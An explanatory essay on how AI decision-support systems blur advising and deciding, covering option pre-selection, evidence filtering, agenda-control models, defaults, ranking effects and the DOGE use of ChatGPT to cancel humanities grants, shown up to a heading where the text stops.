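# Where advice ends and decision begins in AI decision-support systems

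## What decision-support systems do and what counts as deciding

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, forecasts or recommendations for a decision that the person formally makes. Hospitals, banks, public agencies and armed forces use such systems. Recent AI lets the software do much of the work that comes before the formal decision, which makes it less clear who is deciding.

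An official at a public agency has money for one more research grant and six hundred applications. Software discards the applications that fail the criteria, scores the rest and shows the official the ten highest-scoring, with the top one first and two sentences about its merits. The official reads the two sentences and approves that application. The agency's file lists the official as the person who made the award. Did the official choose the project, or only sign off on the software's choice?

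### What the software does

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts what decision-support systems do into three functions. A system can describe, which mostly means filtering large amounts of material and flagging the relevant parts. It can predict, for instance where enemy troops will move. It can recommend, by proposing a course of action or nominating a target. Some systems do only one of these and some do all of them. Decision-support systems are not new. Older ones apply rules that programmers wrote, while the current debate is about machine learning, where the software derives its own rules from data, and about large language models.

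A single output can combine several of these functions. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned and published with its own observations, gives two examples. A descriptive system labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A system with more functions reports 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and advises a strike with long-range artillery. The commander gets a classification, a judgement about danger and a proposal to fire in one line. The grant office's system also combines functions. The two sentences about the top project are description, the score may rest on a forecast that the team will finish on time, and the project's place at the top of the list is a recommendation, whether or not it is labelled as one.

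Decision-support systems are weak at forecasting what people will do. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. A ranking by "likely to finish on time" depends on a forecast about people, and the ranked list may not show how unreliable that forecast is.

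Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, describe users of military decision support as having, by design, the power to accept, revise or reject the software's proposals. The operator of an autonomous weapon system lacks this power because the system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A false output from decision-support software therefore does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, as Blanchard and Bruun point out. How much this protects against harm depends on what the person can notice.

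### The stages before the choice

A standard model in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, divides a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*). Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. In the grant office, the software reads and scores the six hundred applications, the official selects which to fund, and a payment system sends the money.

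The official formally makes the decision at the selection stage, but can choose only among the options left by the earlier stages, and sometimes those stages leave no real choice. Suppose the agency wants to fund the project most likely to finish, and the software estimates the chances of the leading three at 90%, 70% and 65%. Any official who accepts the aim and the estimates has only one sensible choice, so the human selection is a formality. To reach a different result, the official would have to revisit an earlier stage by doubting the 90% estimate, asking to see the discarded applications, or rejecting the aim.

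Someone can do the analysis behind a decision without making the decision. A forecast that a hurricane will hit a town tomorrow may leave the mayor only one sensible choice, but the mayor still decides to evacuate. The mayor knows roughly how reliable hurricane forecasts are, can ask another forecaster, and judges that lives matter more than a day's trade. These conditions may not hold when a complex system does the analysis. Holland Michel worries, a concern the ICRC takes up, that one such system can merge analytical steps that each used to involve a person, so that the human at the end only approves or rejects a finished plan. That person can judge only whether to trust the system, which gets harder with each step the system takes over.

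### Four senses of deciding

Part of the trouble is the verb. To say that someone decided can mean at least four things:

- The person performed the last act, the signature or click after which the outcome followed.
- The person had the authority to refuse.
- The person could have changed the outcome in practice.
- The person acted on their own assessment of the reasons.

In an ordinary decision, one person does all four, so there is no need to tell them apart. The grant official clearly performed the last act and had the authority to refuse. Whether the official could have changed the outcome depends on facts that are not in the file, such as how many other lists were waiting that morning and what happens to staff who send recommendations back. If every refusal triggers a second review that the agency never has time to hold, the authority to refuse has very little practical effect.

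Being able to change the outcome is different from assessing the reasons for it. An official with plenty of time and a tolerant manager could have changed the outcome but may not have bothered to look at the applications. Another official might read all ten closely and conclude that the top one is the best. The two approvals look identical from outside. But if the software had ranked another project first, the first official would have approved that one, while the second would still have picked the same project. Even the second official, though, assessed only ten of the six hundred applications.

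The formal decision-maker is the person recorded as making the decision, who has the authority to refuse the system's recommendation. The effective decision is the step that determined the outcome, regardless of who formally approved it.

A recent American case separated all four senses of deciding. In April 2025, more than 1,400 recipients of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, received notices cancelling their funding. Congress had put the agency's chair in charge of its grants, and the acting chair was Michael McDonald. The work of choosing which grants to cancel fell to two young staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' account of the steps. NEH staff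 had already rated the grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and found none in 1,162 of them. Justin Fox of DOGE gave ChatGPT the short description of each of those 1,162 grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", without defining DEI. He then pasted ChatGPT's answers word for word into a spreadsheet as the rationale.

McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he objected to them, telling Fox that many "mischaracterized" the grants and that the projects his staff had cleared were harmless. He also conceded that Fox had the power to decide, writing "it's your decision" in an email that the Authors Guild, another plaintiff, quotes. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected the advice. Fox then put McDonald's name on the notices and sent them out himself. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants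 unconstitutional* nonetheless describes McDonald as having sent them, as his signature on them would suggest.

The man with the legal authority had assessed the reasons and reached the opposite conclusion, but he changed almost nothing. The men who could change the outcome, one of whom performed the last act, lacked that authority. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) found that DOGE officials had held "decisive authority" over the cancellations without any statute to support it. As for assessing reasons, Fox and Cavanaugh never opened an application. ChatGPT had marked as DEI a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes, and that answer went into the spreadsheet.

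Humans made the effective decision on most of the grants. They presumed that nearly everything open from the previous administration should be ended, and ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for doing so. The American Council of Learned Societies also records that Fox and Cavanaugh went through roughly 400 further grants that neither NEH staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and treated them as wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities. About 40 grants survived in all, and no grant with a DEI label could come off the list. On those figures, a "No" from ChatGPT raised a grant's chance of survival from zero to about one in ten.

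The government had argued that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out context. According to the SDNY Blog, McMahon answered that there is "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." That makes the government responsible for the classifications, but it doesn't establish how much difference they made.

### Why the line matters

Many rules restrict or forbid decisions by AI but do not restrict its advice. Amoroso and colleagues observe that the major nuclear powers seem to agree that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons, but have not ruled out using AI to identify an incoming launch or help select the response. The ICRC holds that under the laws of war humans must judge whether an attack is lawful, but may use computer analysis to inform that judgement. How well such rules work depends on how the line between advising and deciding is drawn. If a signature is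 enough to make a decision human, an organisation can comply just by adding one. The rule would cover even the hurricane forecast if any influence on the outcome counted as deciding. Legislatures and courts have written their own definitions, which need not match any of the four senses.

### The comparison with human advisers

One could object that none of this is new, because officials have long worked from lists that other people drew up. Junior staff filter the options, committees make recommendations, and the minister approves whatever is put first.

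The NEH's grant process before DOGE arrived is a good example. Peer reviewers assessed each application, staff made recommendations, and a National Council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities reviewed them before the chair made the final decision. By law, the chair had to give the Council a reasonable time to make its recommendation but did not have to follow it. According to testimony that McMahon cites, chairs accepted the Council's advice more than 90 percent of the time because they trusted the peer review. If frequent agreement were enough to make the adviser the decider, the Council would have been making the agency's grant decisions for decades. That conclusion seems wrong, or at least it is not what people who worry about AI have in mind. Any test for when software has in effect decided must either count the chair as deciding or imply that a great many human officials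 do not decide either.

The objection is right that the difference is one of degree. But some of the degrees are large.

The plainest difference between automated systems and human staff is scale. Anonymous sources in the Israeli army's targeting division told the magazines +972 and Local Call that automation had increased the division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, as Amoroso and colleagues report. That is roughly a seven-hundredfold increase in recommendations, and no organisation increases its number of reviewers by the same factor. Human staff produce recommendations more slowly, which unintentionally limits how many their superior has to judge.

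The ICRC cites estimates that finding and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours, which could in principle give the commander more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this would happen in nuclear early warning, where less than thirty minutes typically separate launch from impact. AI might detect a launch sooner, but a false alarm would be so catastrophic that someone has to check the answer, and checking may use up all the time gained.

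Opacity is a more mixed case. Human advisers are often bad at explaining themselves, and a rule-based program, which always gives the same output for the same input, can be easier to follow than a colleague's hunch. Machine learning is harder to understand. Fox testified that he was unsure what ChatGPT took "DEI" to mean. He could have asked it, as he could have asked a member of staff, but CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications, so the reply might have had little to do with how ChatGPT produced the label.

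The number of people who rely on the same adviser also matters. A peer reviewer with an odd idea of relevance misjudges a handful of applications, and the next panel has other reviewers. Fox's single question applied the same undefined idea of DEI to 1,162 grants. The same can happen across organisations. If all the agencies in a field consult one model, an applicant it marks down at the first agency is likely to get the same mark at the next, and officials who see only their own agency's list would be unable to detect the pattern.

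## Choosing which options the human sees

Pre-selection means removing alternatives before the human sees them, and the option set is what remains. For example, software might cut 600 grant applications to ten before an official chooses among them. Even if it lists the ten alphabetically, without scores or recommendations, it has ruled out 590 awards that the official had the legal power to make.

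### From six hundred to ten

Every shortlist is drawn from a pool that already excludes some options. At the grant office, the pool contains only people who heard about the call, thought they were eligible and completed the online form. Whoever wrote the call set those limits, probably without thinking of them as part of a decision. When software drafts the options, as when a planning tool proposes three routes for a convoy, the limits come from the model and the instructions it was given. Options excluded at this stage leave no record, since an agency can keep files on applications it rejected but not on ones that were never written.

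Next, the software scores each candidate using only what the model measures. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) assumes in its mathematics that the human observes the whole situation, while the software works from a representation that may omit part of it, such as a doctor's conversations with patients. The official may know something similar about an applicant, but can't use it if the applicant is no longer among the options shown. The developer mostly controls the scoring through the training data, though the agency may have chosen what to predict ("likely to finish on time"). The scores are easy to log, but it is much harder to explain why an application got 61 and not 75.

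The system then shortens the list, and the rule it uses determines which options the human sees. Suppose five applications score 90, 89, 88, 87 and 60. Keeping the top two drops the 88, which is only two points behind the leader. Keeping everything within five points of the leader leaves four applications, and keeping everything above 50 leaves all five. A manager may have chosen the rule, a vendor's engineer may have left it at a default, or a designer may have limited the list to the ten rows that fit on the screen.

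A log of the applications that missed the cut is easy to keep. It shows which applications were removed and their scores, but not whether the cut did any damage, because that depends on what the official would have done with the full pool. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) define this kind of harm precisely for tasks such as naming the object in a blurred picture. Their software ranks the possible labels, always keeps the top one, and keeps any other label whose score is at least 1 − λ, where λ is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the user sets. The person sees only the top label at λ = 0 and every label at λ = 1. The filter does harm when someone who would have chosen correctly without it chooses wrongly because of it.

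Ordinary data cannot show how often that happens, because nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case both with and without the filter. Estimating it requires assuming that anyone who can find the right label in a long list can also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. Under that assumption, the filter does harm only in cases where the person was right without it and the right label missed the threshold. Counting those cases requires a set of cases with known answers that people judged without any filter, which an agency does not have if it has never let anyone read the whole pool.

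Last, the software displays the remaining options. It summarizes a forty-page application in two sentences, and the order and wording of the list also influence the official's choice. Nobody can later check what the official saw unless someone arranged to store the screen as well as the data.

Responsibility for these settings is now being litigated. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's software, which employers use to screen candidates, disproportionately screens out people by race, age and disability. Workday said in its filings that 1.1 billion applications were rejected using its tools in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure doesn't separate applications the software screened out from those recruiters rejected by hand inside the program. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated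 Litigation* (2026), Workday maintains that its customers set the hiring criteria and make the decisions, while the plaintiff argues that its products recommend whom to hire.

The court let the claims proceed because it found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional functions of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). A further decision in June 2026, which lawyers at Duane Morris discuss, also left the merits open. Both sides could be partly right, since an employer can ask for "relevant experience" while the vendor's model determines what counts as relevant.

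### Filtering the evidence

Intelligence staff follow the same steps with reports instead of options. Sensors and informants produce more material than anyone can read, so software scores it for relevance and removes most of it using a threshold, and an analyst reads the rest. The commander may still have every option open, but the case for each one rests on the reports that passed the threshold.

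Suppose ten independent, equally strong reports come in about a convoy, six indicating that it is military and four that it is civilian. If the odds start even and each report doubles them in the direction it points, all ten together give 2⁶ to 2⁴, or 4 to 1 that the convoy is military (80%). Now suppose a filter tuned to find military activity passes five of the six military reports and one of the four civilian ones. An analyst who receives only those six reports, all of them genuine, and weighs them correctly gets 2⁵ to 2¹, or 16 to 1 (94%).

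An analyst who knew how the filter behaved could correct for it, but only with some idea of how many reports it had dropped and which conclusion they supported. Missing evidence is also harder to notice than a missing option. An official might wonder what happened to a well-known laboratory's application, whereas the absence of the three civilian reports only makes the conclusion look more certain. Any target list that staff build from such reports will also look more certain than it should.

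### How much a shortlist settles

Counting bits gives a rough measure of the filter's share of the decision. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely outcomes, so each halving of the number of options removes one bit. If the human would be equally likely to choose any of 100 options without a filter, the uncertainty is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. A shortlist of five leaves log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so the filter has removed 4.32 bits, or 65% of the uncertainty, before the human chooses. The grant office's cut from six hundred to ten removes 5.91 of 9.23 bits, or 64%. Lengthening a shortlist from five options to ten adds only one bit to the human's share.

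This result depends heavily on the assumption that all the options are equally likely. Officials have preferences, and a decent filter keeps many of the options they would have liked anyway. Suppose the five shortlisted options already had a combined 90% chance of being chosen, split evenly, and the other 95 shared the remaining 10%. The initial uncertainty is then only 3.22 bits, and narrowing the choice to five equally likely options removes 0.89 bits, or 28%.

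The number of bits also doesn't measure whether the filter removed the right options. If all the options are equally likely to be picked, the one the human would have picked is missing from the shortlist 95 times in 100. In the case with the 90% favourites, it is missing ten times in 100. An applicant would care far more about that chance than about the number of bits. Measures based on entropy, the general name for this kind of uncertainty, can handle unequal odds, but someone has to supply the odds, and the best source is again a set of decisions that people made without the filter.

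### Take it or leave it

Counting the options leaves out any preference the person filtering them has about which ones survive. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models what happens when the person who controls the agenda has such a preference. In a local referendum, someone such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect that the law has usually fixed in advance, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

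The simplest case has one chooser, whose ideal is 5 and whose fallback, the status quo, is 0. She judges every outcome by its distance from 5, in either direction. Refusing a proposal leaves her five away from her ideal, and so would accepting 10, so she accepts anything from 0 to 10, counting a tie as a yes. A proposer who wants 9 therefore proposes 9 and gets it, even though both of them know she would rather have 5. She can veto the proposal, but that would leave her with 0, not 5.

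How much the proposer can extract depends on the fallback. If it rises from 0 to 3, refusing leaves the person deciding only two away from her ideal of 5, so the most the proposer can get her to accept is 7. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may do better when an agency can raise some tax without asking them, because the agency can no longer threaten them with zero spending. They also describe a highway department that can get voters to spend more on a new bridge when the old one is in worse condition.

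For the grant official, the fallback is whatever happens if nobody approves the list. If unspent money goes back to the treasury in December, the official will accept a fairly poor list in November. The software has no preferences of its own, but somebody chose what its ranking maximises. An official who can only approve or refuse the list has to compare it with the fallback, just as the voter does.

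The effect extends to groups that vote on several alternatives. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that, in some range of circumstances, a person can control what a group decides just by controlling the agenda. The limits of that range were not yet known.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer knows the chooser's preferences and makes a single offer. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) drops both assumptions. A proposer who isn't sure what the chooser will refuse can offer a menu, as a search committee does when it puts forward several candidates. Under some conditions, the proposer's best menu contains everything between the fallback and the proposer's own ideal. This holds, for instance, if the chooser's possible ideals become steadily less probable as they get closer to the proposer's. In the numerical example,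 the menu would run from 0 to 9, and the chooser would take 5.

The proposer's ignorance of what the chooser will accept protects the chooser here. Kartik and colleagues find that, when the menu is an interval of this kind, a proposer who expects more agreement offers less choice because they worry less about refusal. A system that has logged an official's last thousand approvals could remove much of that ignorance, because whoever configures it can use the log to work out what the official will tolerate.

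### Formal and real authority

The voter knows that 5 exists but can't have it, whereas people given a shortlist often don't know what was left off. This gives whoever drew up the list a different kind of power. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate investigates the candidates. At least one project would be a disaster, so a boss who has learned nothing would not pick one herself. She can approve the subordinate's proposal or do nothing, and she approves as long as their interests overlap enough. The subordinate also chooses which findings to pass on, so both the options and the evidence the boss sees may be filtered.

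Let *E* be the chance that the boss finds out for herself what the projects are worth, and *e* the chance that the subordinate does. Her own favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth α*B* on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The left-hand term covers the cases she decides, and the right-hand term covers those the subordinate decides. With *B* = 100, α = 0.6 and *e* = 0.9, if she informs herself half the time, the subordinate decides 45% of cases and her expected payoff is 77. If she has so much work that she informs herself only one time in ten, the subordinate decides 81% of cases and her expected payoff falls to 58.6, even though her formal powers haven't changed.

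Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as two of the conditions that shift real authority downwards. They remark that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

A human subordinate works harder at finding good projects when his boss interferes less, because his proposals are more likely to go through. (The figures above hold his effort fixed.) Software does not work less hard when people overrule it. An organisation that lets its officials' knowledge of the material lapse therefore gives up control without gaining extra effort, unless the vendor's staff respond to how often customers overrule the product.

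An uninformed boss can still protect herself sometimes. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote the case where one of the projects a subordinate might propose would harm her. If he can prove facts about the projects, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled out the harmful one. A grant official could likewise refuse any list without checkable evidence that the top project doesn't duplicate one the agency already funds. This only works against dangers the official can name in advance.

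### The drone experiment

These models describe people who calculate their choices. Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026) tested what people do and feel when software narrows their options. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as a low battery or strong wind. The screen then showed six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could choose from all six actions in every video. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one. Even the group with six had limited options, because the researchers had replaced the flight controls with six buttons so that people who had never flown a drone could do the task.

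Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else did, and they were faster and more accurate. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly on any of these measures. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that people with one action also felt less autonomous, and that they found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. These gaps widened over the ten rounds.

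The one-action group's accuracy was guaranteed, since the only button that worked was the right one. More surprisingly, cutting six actions to two brought no clear gain. This may be because the designers kept the wrong answers that people in a previous study had picked most often, so the filter mainly removed mistakes that few people would have made. However, in a second analysis in the 2024 paper, the six-action group was about 15 percentage points less accurate than the two-action group in the first round, although the gap had almost closed by the ninth.

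Participants rarely rejected every action. The 2026 paper gives the total as 44 of 2,800 decisions, but its figures for the separate groups (22 with one action, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six) add up to 50. The rate is below 2% under either total. The 2,800 also implies 280 participants, six more than the final sample. The low rate is not evidence of deference, because rejecting everything could not save the drone, and the right action was always available in the first nine videos.

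Participants answered the questions about responsibility after the tenth video, in which every action led to a crash. People with six buttons therefore felt more responsible than people with one for a crash that neither group could have prevented. They may have believed that another button would have worked, but their sense of responsibility still seems to have come from having several options rather than from any power over the result.

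The experiment is limited by being a short online simulation with inexperienced participants and nothing at stake. The filter also never removed a right action, because the designers did not want participants to lose trust in the recommendations. This is a more serious limit for the question of who decides, because the results can't show whether people would notice that the best option was missing, or what they would do about it in seven seconds.

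### When narrowing helps

Removing options is often good. A prescribing program that doesn't offer a lethal dose takes away nothing a doctor wanted. An official with six hundred unread applications and one afternoon to review them would have filtered them somehow even without the system, perhaps by reading only the first thirty.

The best evidence for narrowing the options comes from the wildfire game in the 2025 study by Straitouri and colleagues. Its 1,600 participants tried to contain a fire on a grid of a hundred tiles by choosing which burning tile to put out next. The software scored each burning tile from 0 to 1, gave all but the best a small random boost, and let players choose only among tiles within a margin ε of the best score. At ε = 1 players could choose any burning tile, and at ε = 0 they had almost no choice. Players did best with ε near 0.1, when they did 29.65% better than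 people without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. Those figures imply that the software produced most of the gain over unaided players. The players' choices added a little, whereas many combinations of people and AI do no better than the AI alone.

Letting people choose something outside a system's shortlist can lead to worse decisions. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with pictures. Some participants had to choose from the shortlist, while others could also pick "Other" and name something outside it. Participants restricted to the shortlist did better. The others apparently left it at the wrong times, and a strict shortlist doesn't depend on people knowing when to trust it.

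However, these are averages. In the 2024 picture study by Straitouri and colleagues, every threshold that restricted choice removed the right answer for some people who would have found it on their own. The settings with the highest accuracy also exceeded a 1% limit on such cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the loss, since an applicant whom the filter wrongly removed does not benefit from higher average accuracy.

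The games and pictures also have right answers, so the researchers could tune the filter and count its mistakes, but nobody can look up which research project deserved the money. When officials disagree because they value different things, tuning the threshold to past awards settles the disagreement in favour of whoever made them. The case for narrowing the options is strong when the filter removes errors and much weaker when it removes positions that a reasonable official could hold.

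Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that if people feel responsible whenever they are given options, a designer can supply pseudo-choices, which give them no real influence over what matters. For example, the grant official's list could hold one strong project and nine hopeless ones, or ten nearly identical projects from the same laboratory. Faas and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to hold the human responsible if an AI left only one suitable and one unsuitable action. Yet people in their own two-action group, who had one button that worked and one that crashed the drone, felt about as responsible as those with six actions. Perhaps this group's choice was different because the wrong button was tempting, so choosing took some thought. If so, the number of options doesn't reliably show whether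 the choice is real.

People who lose the power to make a decision sometimes find another way to influence it. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main task had become entering information into an AI system and telling applicants its decision. The officers began to manipulate the information they entered to influence the output. They were now exercising their judgement before the scoring, where it would appear in the file only as facts about the borrower.

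## Ranking, defaults and framing

An official who can see every option may still choose differently depending on how the screen presents them. Choice architecture is the order, defaults, wording and layout of the options. The grant office's official may be free to pick any of the ten finalists, but the software can still list one first, tick its box in advance, attach a confidence score, describe it as 80% likely to succeed or 20% likely to fail, and write the summary that the official reads instead of the application.

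### Order

Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of its new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. The order is effectively random, so the paper at the top is on average no better than the others. *It's Good to Be First*, by Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, found that readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and cite the top paper over the next two years. The effect also held for academic institutions, so expertise did not remove it. The published version suggests that busy readers skim the first few papers and stop.

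An official with ten summaries and a busy morning may do the same. Order should matter less to someone who reads all ten before choosing. But the last paper in the email also attracted extra views and citations, so position may affect even people who read to the end.

The order of search results can also change opinions, at least in some experiments. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues asked 3,600 people in 39 countries to research David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals in Britain's 2015 election, on a mock search engine. Participants had up to 15 minutes and the same 30 web pages, half favouring each man. Some saw the pages most favourable to one candidate first, while for others the two sides alternated. When participants were not warned about the bias, the biased order raised the favoured candidate's votes by 39.0%,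 equivalent to going from 50 votes in 100 to about 70.

A banner warning that the ranking was biased cut the increase to 22.1%, and adding a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results removed the effect. Participants who noticed the bias without a warning shifted more than the rest, perhaps because they took the ranking as a sign that one candidate was better.

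Not every study finds that the order of search results changes people's opinions. In a preregistered experiment by Timmermans and colleagues, people with mild views on debated topics saw balanced sets of search results, ordered with varying degrees of bias. The order made no difference to how much their attitudes changed. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, report shifts on a wide range of topics but limit their conclusion to people who have not yet formed a strong opinion. A grant official reading about ten unfamiliar projects is often in that position, but a doctor assessing a patient she has treated for years is not.

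### Defaults and recommendations

A default is the option that takes effect unless the user changes it. A "recommended" label is weaker, because nothing happens until the user acts. Many screens combine the two by ticking the recommended option in advance, so one click confirms it.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt out of an option with people who had to opt in. Making the option the default raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Ten of the 58 were not statistically significant, and in two the default reduced uptake.

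People may keep a default because they read it as advice, because they treat it as what they already have, or because changing it takes effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly the design of each study they reviewed would trigger each of these reasons. Defaults worked better when they looked like advice or like the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. It does vary in real systems, as in Chile, which once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card and later required a notarised statement.

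The advice explanation also suggests when defaults have less effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. They also suspect that firm preferences make people somewhat less susceptible to defaults, which might explain why defaults had less effect on environmental choices than on consumer ones.

A default can also seem powerful when it has little effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an organ-donation study in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42% when refusal was the default. When there was no default and participants had to choose, 79% agreed. The donation default therefore added only three percentage points, and the refusal default accounted for nearly all of the 40-point gap. To measure the effect of a pre-ticked box, an agency would need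 to compare it with a screen on which nothing is ticked.

### The dispute over effect sizes

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change to the setting in which people make a choice that leaves them free to choose otherwise and doesn't alter their incentives much. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 400 results on nudges of all kinds, with a corrected average effect of *d* = 0.43. In an earlier version, the average was 0.45 and defaults had the largest effect of any technique, at 0.62.

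Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Journals are more likely to publish studies of nudges that worked, so the average of published results is too high. After correcting for this, they estimated an average effect of *d* = 0.04, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.14. If half of people would have chosen an option anyway, the uncorrected effect of 0.43 would raise that share to about 71%, and an effect of 0.04 would raise it to 52%.

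The correction affected some kinds of nudge more than others. For nudges that supply or reword information, Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that the average effect is zero. For nudges that change how a choice is structured, which include defaults, the estimate was 0.12 (range 0.00 to 0.43), and the evidence was about evenly balanced between some average effect and none. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, made an exception for defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own data for publication bias and found, if anything, that studies with larger effects were missing, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

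Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on the correction's assumption that the true effects of nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative results. Those results may exist, or most nudges may do a little good and a few do a lot. Among nudges that work in the intended direction, the two corrected models imply average effects of 0.26 and 0.44. Those averages are bound to be positive because they leave out the negative half of the curve. They are a reason to think that some nudges work, but they don't help much in predicting whether a new one will.

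Researchers avoid this problem when they report all their trials, including the unsuccessful ones. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) collected all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", which test such changes for governments. The 126 trials covered more than 23 million people. Their average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for trials in academic journals, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review.

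Nudges may influence professionals too. *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a meta-analysis, examined whether prompts and similar nudges led clinicians to talk to patients about what they wanted from treatment. The nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by about four. However, the effects expected in a new setting ranged from cutting the odds by more than half to multiplying them by 47, and none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias.

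The averages are therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular screen. A pre-ticked box in the grant office might change the outcome of one award in four or of none, and the agency can find out only by testing it.

### Gains, losses and confidence scores

Any system that reports a probability has to choose how to word it. "An 80% chance of success" and "a 20% chance of not succeeding" give the same information, but people choose differently depending on whether outcomes are described as gains or losses. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis that found a framing effect of *d* = 0.31 for risky choices, less than half their own figure for defaults.

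With language models, the wording of the user's question can also change the advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to start a treatment or make an investment. They gave each scenario to seven models at four levels of probability, worded once as the chance of success and once as the chance of failure. The advice, which could be yes, no or uncertain, changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when the question mentioned success and advised against when it mentioned failure.

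The rate ranged from 63% for GPT-4o-mini to about 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B, though newer models than these seven are now in use. In a smaller test on three of the models, putting the probabilities into a standard form before the model answered cut the rate of changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. An agency could build that step into its software, so the official would not need to know about the problem.

More information may also weaken framing effects in people. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students could open cards with further facts before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Those who opened at most one card showed a 19-point gap between the gain and loss wordings, while those who opened more showed no clear gap. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been more careful and already harder to sway.

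A confidence score influences how closely the official examines a case. The official may approve a case scored at 95% at once but open the file for one scored at 60%. This is a sensible use of limited time if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the cases scored at 95% turn out as the software predicted. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, models rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and the rating for the same facts moved by 0.7 points on average when only the wording of the question changed. People who read the models' explanations without seeing the ratings noticed no clear difference in certainty, so an official who ignored the number and read the text might have been less affected by the wording.

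### Summaries

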